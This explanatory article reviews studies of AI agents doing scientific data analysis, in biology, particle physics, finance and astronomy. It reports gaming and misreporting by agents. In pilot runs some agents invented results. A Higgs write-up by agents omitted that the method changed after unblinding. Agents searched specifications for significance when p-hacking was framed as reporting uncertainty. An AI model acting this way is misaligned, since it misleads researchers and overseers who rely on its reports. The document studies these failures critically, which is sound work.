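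The published hazard ratio of 2.46 has a logarithm of 0.90, and its p-value of 0.007 corresponds to a z-score of 2.70, so the standard error is roughly 0.90/2.70, or 0.33. If a random signature varied only a third as much between patients and had no relationship with recurrence, its standard error would be about three times as large, or 1.0. Chance would then push its log hazard ratio beyond 0.90 in either direction about 37% of the time, which is almost exactly the audit's figure. Nusrat and Nusrat don't report how much the random scores varied, so this only shows that the units could account for the whole discrepancy.

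Nusrat and Nusrat could have avoided the problem by giving each signature's hazard ratio per standard deviation of its own score. Concordance doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on how the score ranks the patients, and it suggests that Kosmos's signature contains some information. In their results, Nusrat and Nusrat agree that there is a signal, but in their abstract they conclude from the p-value of 0.374 that there is none. The concordance of 0.613 is modest, however. If Kosmos used these patients to choose the 12 genes, that figure is probably also too high, and the signature would do worse with new patients.

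#### How far to trust the audit

Random genes are an imperfect comparison for all three hypotheses. Genes in the same pathway become more or less active together, while randomly chosen ones mostly don't, and some genes are barely active. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their method treats genes as interchangeable. They matched the number of genes in each set, but suggest that later audits could also match features such as gene activity.

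They say Kosmos produced one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one. The evidence seems to show instead that CDO1 and the prostate signature are worth testing on new data, that OGT has little support, and that the claim about p53 was never properly tested. The audit also can't provide an error rate for Kosmos, because it covered so few claims, all from one field. Its most useful contribution is its method, which takes little computing and tests whether a reproducible result is any better than random genes would give, which the company's experts weren't asked to judge.

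### The current version of Kosmos

Edison Scientific has since replaced the system that these scientists checked, which White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. The old version took one set of instructions and worked alone until it finished. The new one discusses the approach with the user and accepts feedback as it works, so a scientist can question a statistical test before its result reaches a report.

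Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 102-statement check or the random-gene audit on the new version, and White and colleagues give no new accuracy figure. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page lists scores for 20 AI models on BixBench3, a set of computational biology tasks the size of a research study, but none for Kosmos. In 2026 the company announced an agreement to deploy Kosmos across Pfizer's research and development, where it will work with Pfizer's private data. Outside scientists won't be able to re-analyse those results unless Pfizer shares the data.

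## Particle physics: significance claims reviewed by agents and physicists

The scientists who checked Kosmos started from finished reports. Particle physicists try to prevent some errors earlier through blinding, which means deciding how to analyse their data before they look at the part that determines the result.

A team might search for a particle that would produce extra collisions, or events, near a certain mass. The team hides the events near that mass, called the signal region, and develops its method on simulated data and events from elsewhere. It decides which events to keep, estimates the background (ordinary events that look like the signal) and works out how large the errors might be before it "unblinds" the signal region. Each of these decisions can shift the result a little. A physicist who can see the result may keep looking for mistakes while it looks wrong and stop once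 it looks right. This biases the result towards the expected value, even if every correction is sensible.

### Just Furnish Context

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, describe a system in which AI agents carry out the whole analysis, blinding included. They published the paper in March and revised it in June with new analyses. The system, Just Furnish Context, runs on Claude Code. Its agents work with public data from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at an electron–positron collider that CERN ran until 2000, and from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist writes a short description of what to measure, and the work then goes through six steps:

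1. The agents look up earlier analyses, write a plan and define the signal region.
2. They explore the data, write the code that selects events and estimate the background.
3. They run the full statistical analysis on simulated data, and add artificial signals of known size to check that the analysis recovers them.
4. They run it on a random 10% of the real data in the signal region.
5. The system stops until a physicist makes a decision. The physicist receives a draft write-up, a seven-point checklist and the 10% results, and can approve, request changes or end the analysis.
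6. With approval, the agents analyse the full data and write the final paper.

Reviewer agents check the work during the analysis. One receives only the original request and the write-up, so that it judges them as an outside physicist would. Another compares the analysis with the system's written standards, and a third suggests improvements. A separate checker looks for impossible values, such as negative numbers of events. An arbiter agent then decides whether the analysis can continue. The full panel reviews the results from 10% of the data, but only one reviewer and the automatic checks cover the full-data results before the final write-up.

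The blinding has some weaknesses. The agents are instructed not to open the signal region, but Moreno and colleagues themselves warn that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context.

The 10% sample can also reveal the final result. This is less of a problem in a search for a rare particle, where a tenth of the data shows little. But one ALEPH measurement gave a final value of 4.751, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.0014 and a total uncertainty of 0.224, nearly all of it from the apparatus and the modelling. A random tenth of those data would typically give a value within about 0.004 of the final one, so the agents would know the result before any physicist had decided whether they could see it.

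Agents can still know the expected result when the data is hidden from them. When they measured the number of neutrino types for the March version, their instructions included the published answer, 2.9840 ± 0.0082. People face the same problem when they repeat a famous measurement, so they sometimes have a computer add a secret number to the result to hide its true value until the method is final.

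### A test that every fit passed

Moreno and colleagues describe several statistical problems in the June analyses. Agents, rather than people, caught most of them.

One case involved a goodness-of-fit test for a Higgs boson analysis. The null hypothesis in such a test is that the model describes the data, so a small p-value is evidence against the model. An agent had written its own version of the test, and every fit got a p-value of about 0.99. This should have been a warning, even though such high values seem to show an excellent fit. If a model is right and the test works, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.99 or more should occur in only about 1 in 100 fits.

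A standard goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.065. The test compares the fitted model with one that matches every part of the data exactly, and repeats the comparison on many simulated datasets. About 6.5% of the simulated datasets fitted at least as badly as the real data. In their write-up, the agents took this to mean that the model describes the data well, again treating a non-significant result as if it showed no difference.

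In an ALEPH analysis from March, an agent generated 500 simulated datasets that differed only by chance, but tested the fit using uncertainties that also included much larger systematic errors. This made the fit look too good. The agent measured the fit with χ², the sum of the squared discrepancies, each divided by its squared uncertainty. With ten data points, χ² should average about 10, but the simulated datasets averaged 1.53, which the textbook formula converts to a p-value of 0.999. The agent noticed this and explained it in its notes. The Higgs test may have had a different fault, but overestimated uncertainties make almost any model appear to fit well.

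The system's automatic alarms include one for a very bad fit, but Moreno and colleagues list none for a fit that is too good.

### An exclusion claim that didn't hold up

Another June analysis measured how jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, split as they form. The agents compared ALEPH data with four simulations, three from versions of the program PYTHIA and one from Sherpa. The measured total number of splittings was 9–18% higher than the simulations predicted. A draft claimed that the data excluded the simulations "at high significance", but it had oversimplified the correlations between the uncertainties.

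Suppose, for example, that a measurement has ten data points, each 12% above the prediction with an uncertainty of 6%, so each is two sigma too high. If the ten errors are independent, χ² is 10 × 2² = 40, and the p-value is about 0.00002. But if all the uncertainty comes from one shared source, such as a miscalibrated detector that raises every point together, there is only one two-sigma discrepancy, with a p-value of 0.046.

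In the ALEPH measurement, a single pattern that raises or lowers all the points together accounts for 66% of the variance. Including the full correlations in the formula doesn't always fix the problem, though. For example, if two measurements of the same quantity give 1.5 and 1.0, each with an independent error of 10% and a shared error of 20%, the usual formula for combining them gives 0.88, which is lower than both. This is because 20% of 1.0 is a smaller amount than 20% of 1.5, so the formula treats the low measurement as far more precise. The same effect appeared in the agents' full-correlation fit, which gave scaling factors between 0.32 and 0.68 for predictions that were already too low. The agents recognised the problem and went back to a simpler method.

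The final version does not claim to exclude any simulation. It also allows for uncertainty in the simulations, from about 6% to 20% depending on the data point. With this allowance, the p-values for the PYTHIA versions range from 0.16 to 0.67, and Sherpa's is about 0.01. Without it, χ² is between 7 and 15 times the number of data points. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the size of this uncertainty, which the agents assumed based on another group's calculation.

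That allowance may now be too large. When the agents also rescaled each simulation to match the overall number of splittings, χ² fell to about half the number of data points or less, and the p-values were close to 1. The agents interpreted this as agreement, but it could also mean that they overestimated the uncertainty or again treated shared errors as independent.

### The Higgs result that moved

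The Higgs analysis also changed in a way that is harder to judge. The agents were measuring the signal strength, which is the rate at which Higgs bosons are produced and decay into pairs of tau particles, divided by the rate that theory predicts. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and 0 means there is no such signal. The result was 0.34 ± 1.20 after unblinding, but the final result was 1.20 ± 1.13.

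In between, the agents replaced an assumption about the top-quark background with a measurement. Top quarks usually decay into bottom quarks, so events with a jet that appears to come from a bottom quark are a good place to measure this background. The agents had kept such events out of the signal region. When they added them to the fit as a separate group, the fitted top-quark background was only 65% of what the simulation predicted (0.653 ± 0.078). They multiplied the top-quark background in the signal region by the same factor. This left more events to attribute to the Higgs boson, so the signal strength rose.

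There are good reasons to accept this correction. Physicists often measure a background this way, and a measurement is usually better than an assumption. The simulation had predicted too many events in all three groups the agents used for the check, which is a fault regardless of the Higgs result. Those events contain very little Higgs signal, so it would be hard to tune the correction to get a particular answer.

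But the correction came after the agents had seen 0.34. If the first result had been 1.20, they might never have gone back to the top-quark background. An analysis like this has about 20 sources of systematic error, and correcting some would raise the result while correcting others would lower it. If analysts re-examine them only until the answer looks right, the final value will tend to be too close to 1, even though they can defend every change. Blinding is meant to prevent this bias, but the compulsory human decision couldn't prevent it here because it comes before the agents open the full data.

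The correction also needs a check by someone who knows the detector. A shortfall of 35% could mean there are fewer top quarks than the simulation predicts. It could also mean the software recognises bottom-quark jets less often in real data than in simulation. In that case, extra top-quark events would enter the signal region, and the background estimate there should go up instead of down. The fit allows for some error of this kind, but 35% is a large discrepancy.

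The change of 0.86 is within the total uncertainty, so the two results don't contradict each other. But it is nearly four times the statistical uncertainty of 0.23, so the choice of background affects the result much more than chance does. Neither result is a detection of the Higgs boson. The final one is only 1.15 sigma above zero, a one-sided p-value of about 0.12.

The agents emphasise in their write-up that 1.20 "lands directly on" the value CMS published for the same type of decay, 1.01 ± 0.41. But the uncertainty is so wide that any result between about −1.4 and 3.4 would have agreed within two sigma, including the old result, 0.34. CMS also published a combined value for several types of tau decay, 0.78 ± 0.27, and the old and new results are about equally far from it.

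The agents reproduced the final result almost exactly with Combine, the statistics software that CMS uses, which is good evidence that they computed it correctly. But they gave Combine the same model, including the new background, so this check doesn't test whether they should have changed the model. Moreno and colleagues report both values. The agents' write-up gives only the final one, and someone who read it alone wouldn't know that the method had changed after unblinding. The agents could have planned the top-quark measurement before unblinding, or at least reported the result both ways.

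### Agreement with published values

Moreno and colleagues compare nine of the agents' June results with published ones. They divide each difference by the combined uncertainty:

gap = (agents' value − published value) / √(agents' uncertainty² + published uncertainty²)

The fourth column of this table shows how many times larger the agents' uncertainty is than the published one.

| Quantity | Published | Agents | Uncertainty ratio | Gap (sigma) |
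|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 13 | −0.6 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.9 | −3.4 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 12 | +1.3 |
| Number of neutrino types | 2.9840 ± 0.0082 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 21 | −0.7 |
| Bottom-quark share of those decays | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 16 | −0.1 |
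| Bottom-quark asymmetry | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | 5.2 | +0.8 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 22 | −0.6 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 2.8 | +0.2 |

Eight of the nine values are within two sigma, but the agents' uncertainties are so wide that a value would have to be far off to fail this test. For the strength of the strong force, any value between about 0.08 and 0.16 would have passed. The agents' value for the mass of the Z boson is off by eight times the published uncertainty, yet the gap is only 0.6 sigma.

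The exception is the width of the Z boson, which is related to how quickly it decays. The agents' uncertainty was only about three times the published one, the closest match among the eight ALEPH results. Their value was 3.4 sigma below the published value. If both uncertainties were right, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 1,500 comparisons. The true disagreement is probably worse, because the formula treats the two results as independent even though both come from ALEPH's records of Z decays. The agents must have made a mistake or underestimated their uncertainty.

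A wide uncertainty can be the honest choice when an analyst lacks the original calibrations, and it may still be enough to answer the question. The agents' estimate of the number of neutrino types, 2.86 ± 0.17, is five sigma from two and more than six sigma from four, so it still supports the conclusion that there are three. But when a result passes because its uncertainty is wide, that is weak evidence that the analysis behind it was right.

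### What agent review missed

The March version included a separate measurement of the number of neutrino types, using data from DELPHI. Dietrich Liko, a physicist who works on DELPHI's public data, reviewed it. He points out in *From prompt to paper* that some of the data seemed to be missing and that the agents hadn't selected runs, the separate periods of data-taking. They also hadn't used each run's luminosity records, which show how many collisions to expect.

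These faults affect the basic measurement, the rate at which Z bosons form. Physicists calculate this rate by dividing the number of events by the luminosity, so it comes out too low if some events are missing but the luminosity covers the whole year. The agents used published numbers to rescale the data, which partly guaranteed that their result would agree with the published one. Liko thinks a person would have made different decisions, because the other quantities in the analysis all derive from this rate.

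Liko also found a beginner's mistake in the agents' program, which saved momenta in a column of fixed width. DELPHI sometimes assigned absurdly high momenta to badly measured particles, and these values came out as rows of asterisks that made the events unreadable. The agents had picked up the fixed-width format from one of DELPHI's simple examples. Liko was otherwise impressed, particularly by their ability to write code for PATCHY, a decades-old program for managing software.

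The reviewer agents missed all of these faults, though they caught other errors in the March analyses. One was a χ² test that required inverting a matrix with a condition number of about 10¹⁹. The condition number shows how much the inversion can magnify rounding errors, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the result was meaningless. A number like that is easier to spot than missing data files, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what should have been there. In the March version, the reviewers also ran on the same model as the agents they were reviewing, Claude Opus 4.6, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

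Agents didn't always correct the errors they found. Moreno and colleagues call "correct diagnosis, deferred treatment" the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. In the March version of the Higgs analysis, the agents found that muons were being misidentified as tau particles and contaminating their background estimate, but they wrote 55 pages without fixing the problem. GPT-5.4 similarly identified the unusual tumours but ran the regression anyway.

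People dealt with some of these faults by changing the instructions. The June prompt for the Higgs analysis contains two instructions to apply a strict filter against muons. It also sets a minimum uncertainty for one of the main backgrounds because the public data lack certain calibrations. The agents then worked without human input until the 10% results were ready, but the prompt had already given them some human expertise. The June version's results don't include the DELPHI analyses.

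### How much should physicists check?

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to measure thrust in ALEPH data from 1994. Thrust describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single axis. The agents wrote all the code, while physicists set each task, reviewed the output and sent it back with corrections. The physicists had to approve the event selection, the correction for detector effects, the method for combining uncertainties, the final figures and the interpretation before the agents could build on them.

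They also checked the results of each stage, comparing the number of selected events with ALEPH's published figures and looking for sudden jumps in the uncertainties from one data point to the next. When they inspected the directions of the events, they found too many in one direction and traced the excess to a particular part of the detector.

Thrust was deliberately chosen as a demanding test. Physicists have measured it to within a few per cent or better, and Badea and colleagues argue that an AI system's mistakes are unlikely to go unnoticed at that precision, though larger uncertainties can conceal them. The nine comparisons above support this argument. But the thrust measurement isn't a blind test, because the agents had the published ALEPH paper from the start. No published study seems to compare close supervision with Just Furnish Context on the same measurement, so it is unclear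 how many more errors the extra human work prevents.

The two groups agree that people must take responsibility for the result but differ on what people should review. Moreno and colleagues want physicists to decide what to measure and when to unblind, and then to examine the finished analysis as thoroughly as they would any other paper from a large experiment. They suggest that physicists might also write new code to reproduce the most important results. They state on the project's web page that their own automated analyses haven't yet had that kind of review. Badea, Bossi and colleagues (2026) argue in a July talk abstract, *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, that the physicist should make the analysis choices, validate each step and keep the tasks small enough to inspect.

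Close supervision is more likely to catch a bad choice before the rest of the analysis depends on it. But physicists who inspect the results at every step can steer an analysis towards the expected answer, just as agents can. Blinding would therefore be useful under either approach.

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich review machine learning across fundamental physics, including agents, in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (July 2026). They argue that modern AI models are too complex for physicists to keep relying on designing methods with error rates guaranteed in advance, so physicists have to test the finished system instead. If a model's description of the background is slightly wrong, an analysis that uses it may report a particle that doesn't exist or hide one that does, and a person who reads the code might find nothing wrong. Grosso and colleagues therefore think human reviewers have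 to check whether the stated probabilities are right and under what conditions the method remains reliable.

Physicists are unusually well placed to test how often an analysis reports a false discovery, because they have detailed simulations. They can generate thousands of artificial experiments with no new particle, run the analysis on each and count the discoveries it reports. For a fixed program, this gives the false positive rate directly. An agent may choose a different method each time, so the test would have to repeat the agent's whole analysis, which takes about ten hours with Just Furnish Context. Checking a threshold of 0.05 would take at least a few hundred runs, and checking five sigma directly would take millions. Moreno and colleagues haven't yet measured how much the results vary across repeated runs of the same prompt, and list this as future work.

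## Many agents given the same data and question

Finance researchers Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much results vary between runs of other agents. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, they gave 150 agents the same data and the same six questions. They kept the agents apart because some had looked at each other's work in trial runs.

All the agents ran on Claude Code, 100 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Claude Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. For each question, an agent chose a measure, estimated its average yearly change and tested the null hypothesis of no change. A typical run took just under an hour and cost about $3.

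The spread in the agents' results is a nonstandard error, which measures how much an estimate varies when different analysts use the same data. A standard error measures chance variation between samples. Albert Menkveld and colleagues introduced the term "nonstandard error" in 2024, after 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on one dataset. The teams' choices added about as much uncertainty as sampling did.

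### Six questions about one fund

The table shows the agents' estimates in per cent per year. The spread is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the estimates.

| Question | Median | Middle half of agents | Spread | Most influential choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | −0.74 to 1.70 | 2.43 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio; signed or absolute values |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | −6.63 to −6.21 | 0.43 | Original values or logarithms |
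| Realized spread (the part that dealers keep) | 4.75 | 2.33 to 7.61 | 5.28 | How to weight the trades |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | −4.60 to 6.09 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 3.00 to 3.54 | 0.54 | Original values or logarithms |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | −13.23 to −2.89 | 10.34 | Impact per trade or Amihud ratio (price change per dollar traded) |

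The disagreement over trading volume is the simplest to explain. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while 60 measured it in shares and typically found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the fund's price more than doubled over the decade. If the number of shares traded falls by a third while the price doubles, the dollar value still rises by a third. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation in the volume estimates.

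Market efficiency is harder to measure. In an efficient market, prices should follow a random walk, so past price changes don't help to predict the next one. Autocorrelation, which measures whether they do, should be zero. The variance ratio compares the variance of price changes over long and short intervals. In a random walk, five-minute changes have five times the variance of one-minute changes, so the ratio is 1 after adjusting for interval length.

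Even agents that chose the same measure, autocorrelation, could find opposite trends. Those that used absolute values typically found an increase of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%. Suppose the autocorrelation is 0.03 every day in the first year and alternates between 0.08 and −0.04 in the last. Its average falls from 0.03 to 0.02, which suggests a more efficient market, but its average absolute value doubles to 0.06, which suggests a less efficient one.

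The agents mostly agreed on the direction of the other four trends. All 150 found that the quoted spread had narrowed, and at least 90% agreed on the sign for realized spread, volatility and price impact. Gao and Xiao write that results also ranged from insignificant to significant, but they don't count how many agents rejected each null hypothesis.

In a November follow-up, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, compared the spread between agents with the standard error that a typical agent reported. The spread was 0.6 to 15 times the standard error, and more than three times for four of the six questions. If all the agents had used one method on separate samples, the middle half of their estimates would span only about 1.35 standard errors. So for most of the questions, the choice of method affected the estimates more than chance did.

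### Feedback and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents' results closer together by having two AI reviewers criticise each report and the agents revise their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, their results moved away from the median about as often as towards it, and the spread stayed almost the same.

Next, each agent read the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest, and could revise its own report again. By the end, the variation among the agents' results had shrunk by 98% for the quoted spread, 80% for price impact and 43% for the realized spread. It had grown by 78% for volatility and more than doubled for market efficiency, where many agents adopted the variance ratio but disagreed about whether to keep its sign.

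For trading volume, the spread didn't change at all, even though most of the agents switched measures. Of the 90 that had counted dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. Two of the top reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. A good argument for either dollars or shares should have moved agents mostly in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the top reports without judging whether the new measure was better.

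The evidence for imitation is weaker on other questions. After reading the top reports, 96% of agents allowed separately for 2020 and 2022 when they estimated the trend in volatility, up from 1%. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for markets, so this could be an improvement. It also cut the typical estimate from about 3% a year to 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether the agent used logarithms. The agents' agreement doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. The AI reviewers may also have passed on their own preferences, since they chose the reports that the agents read.

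### A more precise question

Much of the disagreement about SPY came from ambiguous questions. For example, "Did daily trading volume change over time?" could refer to volume in dollars or in shares. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, first published in February 2026, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu removed this ambiguity by telling each agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

The agents analysed three datasets. They used the first to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and the second, from a randomised trial, to test whether AI assistance slows programmers down. They used the third, an American election survey, to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They produced 4,946 analyses.

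The conclusions still varied on all three datasets. In the television analyses that passed a validity check, the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive. The agents used different control variables, regression methods and standard errors, and combined the survey years in different ways.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to demanding the strongest possible evidence for it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

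The validity check was necessary because in pilot runs some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. An auditor agent read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It rejected analyses that estimated the wrong quantity, gave no measure of uncertainty or reported results that the auditor couldn't find in the record. Of the 4,946 analyses, 3,303 (67%) passed.

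The auditor rejected 53–57% of analyses when the instructions encouraged a search for support, and still rejected 21–23% when they didn't. Across models, the rejection rate ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that model's low rate may partly reflect mistakes it makes as an analyst and overlooks as an auditor. Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such auditors an open question.

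More detailed instructions can narrow the spread of estimates. When the agents received one human team's written method for analysing the soccer data, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

### One match out of twelve

A published paper often leaves some choices open too. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents try to reproduce a 2022 estimate of how widely a population of stars with few heavy elements is spread around the centre of the Milky Way. The published figure is about 2.70 kiloparsecs (about 8,800 light years). In every run, the agents confirmed that the stars are concentrated towards the centre, but their figures didn't match the published one.

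The method section didn't specify which stars to include (three options), whether to exclude the sky near the plane of the galaxy (two options), or whether to correct a known bias in the measured parallaxes (two options). Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. Wang and colleagues specified all 12 combinations in advance and ran them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was close to 2.70.

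The parallax correction is only 0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond, but it greatly changes the calculated distances of distant stars. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A star with a parallax of 0.125 seems to be 8 kiloparsecs away, but the correction raises its parallax to 0.145 and reduces the distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The paper mentioned the correction, but the agents didn't recognise that it affected this calculation until they had the 12 results to compare.

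The original astronomers may not have used the matching combination. The twelve results range from 2.16 to 3.53 and are about 0.12 apart on average, so one could easily fall near 2.70 by chance. In early attempts, the agents also selected nearly 30,000 stars using the published rules, compared with 18,000 to 20,000 in the original analysis, and Wang and colleagues couldn't find out why.

Such gaps may be common. Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from the journal *Nature* and found that 11 didn't fully specify how to get from the data to the result. But they don't name the models they used or say how many runs they did, so their study can't show how often a particular agent would overlook something like the parallax correction.

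### Errors and divergences

Eleven of the 12 star estimates differ from the published one, but a different estimate isn't necessarily an error. *AI “Errors”* (O’Donovan, 2026) discusses a study in which GPT-5.2 repeatedly analysed the data that Menkveld's 164 teams had used. That study counted systematic departures from the human results as AI "errors". O’Donovan proposes keeping "error" for clear mistakes, such as faulty code, wrong units or an estimate of the wrong quantity, and using "divergence" for defensible choices that most human researchers wouldn't make.

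Counting shares instead of dollars is a divergence, while inventing a result is an error. Leaving out the parallax correction seems closer to an error, since the paper mentions it and the bias is well known. A benchmark with a single reference answer, such as P-Bench, can't distinguish divergences from errors.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 agent analyses, with three reviewers per analysis. In 31 cases, at least two of the three found no major error. But the reviewers' agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They also read summaries rather than code, so they couldn't have found bugs in the code. The share of analyses without a serious error may therefore be lower than 31 out of 40.

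In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao had agents separate errors from divergences before anyone knew the results. One agent listed the choices that a published study could have made, and another ruled out the invalid ones. Other agents ran the remaining combinations and checked the code. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten studies from a management journal, at a cost of $28 to $96 per study. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten, but the number of alternative analyses that supported the published conclusion varied widely.

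In one study, 95% of the valid analyses found an effect in the published direction, but only 3% were also statistically significant. The original researchers had calculated their standard errors for groups smaller than those that received the treatment, much as the ordinary test in the clinic example treated patients as independent. The agents classed this as an error. But that verdict depends on an agent's judgement of what is valid, and outsiders can't check it because Gao and Xiao keep the ten studies anonymous. Gao and Xiao warn against treating such results as automatic verdicts.

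### What one p-value leaves out

A p-value accounts for chance in the data, but not for the other analyses that a competent person might have run. Miao, Pritchard and Zou estimated how much the choice of analysis can matter, using survey data on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They collected 4,392 agent analyses that had passed an AI review. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was 0.040 wide, while the average 95% confidence interval was 0.014 wide. Some agents had instructions to hold strong views for or against immigration, which probably widened the range.

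A rough calculation shows the effect on significance. The ordinary test in the clinic example gave an estimate of 5 mmHg with a standard error of 2, so z = 2.5 and p = 0.012. Suppose that test had been valid, but estimates from other defensible analyses also had a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard error would be √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, which would lower z to 1.77 and raise p to 0.08.

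This calculation only makes sense if the analyses estimate the same thing. For example, averaging the dollar and share figures for SPY would give a growth rate that describes neither. When the analyses estimate different things, it is better to report both results and explain the difference.

The p-value can also be wrong for the chosen analysis itself if the agent picked that analysis after seeing the results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, illustrate this with a simple program that tests six unrelated outcomes, none of which has a real effect. It reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The chance that it reports a p-value of 0.05 or less is:

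0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁶) = 0.22

A reader who sees only the final test would assume a false-positive rate of 5%. How an agent chooses its analysis is harder to write down than how this program does, but researchers can rerun an agent, which they can't do with a person's train of thought. Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on random parts of the data. If it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis gives a small p-value, the reported p-value is too low, and they use the difference in frequency to correct it.

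### When the copies agree

Repeating a run is a good way to expose a result that depends on a hidden choice. In *ASTRA* (2026), 12 agent runs on identical astronomical data split six to six on whether gravity holds certain filaments together. A single run would have given a definite answer and no hint of the split. Newer models also vary between runs. According to *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5 proposed different physical models and methods of analysis when it planned the same study 30 times.

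Agreement is harder to interpret, because copies of the same model tend to choose the same methods. On market efficiency, all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. Gao and Xiao also gave the SPY task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. The spread on that question fell from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points. A user who ran only the Codex agents would have seen near-unanimous evidence that trading had declined, but 80% of the Opus agents measured volume in dollars, which shows growth.

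The design effect from the clinic example shows how weak such agreement can be as evidence. Suppose half the variance in the agents' errors comes from habits they all share, so ρ = 0.5. The design effect for 35 agents is then 1 + 34 × 0.5 = 18, so they are equivalent to 35/18, or about two, independent analysts. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two. Nobody knows the value of ρ, and it surely differs between tasks. But shared errors are clearly common, since GPT-5.4 failed all three attempts on about a third of P-Bench's hard tasks.

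In the SPY study, agents calculating the realized spread or price impact had to work out whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. The usual method for this performs poorly on a fund that trades as fast as SPY, yet none of the 150 agents checked how accurate its classification was. If the method biases the estimates, it could bias most of them in the same direction, and comparing the agents' results wouldn't reveal it.

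Using models from several companies should help, because they tend to analyze data differently. The Claude and Codex agents both estimated the typical change in the quoted spread at −6.2% a year, and this agreement is better evidence than 150 Claude agents alone would provide. It is still weaker evidence than agreement between independent human teams, because different companies' models are trained on much of the same published research and can pick up the same mistakes.

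## When the user wants a significant result

Most of the agents that analysed SPY or the stars near the galactic centre had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but users often do. A researcher may need a significant result to get published, and a product manager may have promised that a new feature would raise sales. An agent that tries to please them can run dozens of specifications in a few minutes and report the one that gives the result they hoped for.

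### 640 sessions with null results

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents go looking for a significant result when the user presses for one. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. An honest analysis of these data should find little, so a large effect suggests that the agent went looking for one. The eight prompts combined two ways of describing the research with four levels of pressure to find something significant. Each agent analyzed each study ten times with each prompt, for a total of 640 sessions (4 studies × 8 prompts × 10 runs × 2 agents).

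*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents kept their estimates stable under neutral requests and even when the prompt openly asked for significant results. They refused the open requests as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they worked systematically through alternative specifications, and the estimates grew.

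This request is harder to refuse because running many specifications is good practice if the analyst reports them all. Gao and Xiao measured nonstandard errors this way. P-hacking can use identical code, so an agent that looks for misconduct in the analysis itself may not find any.

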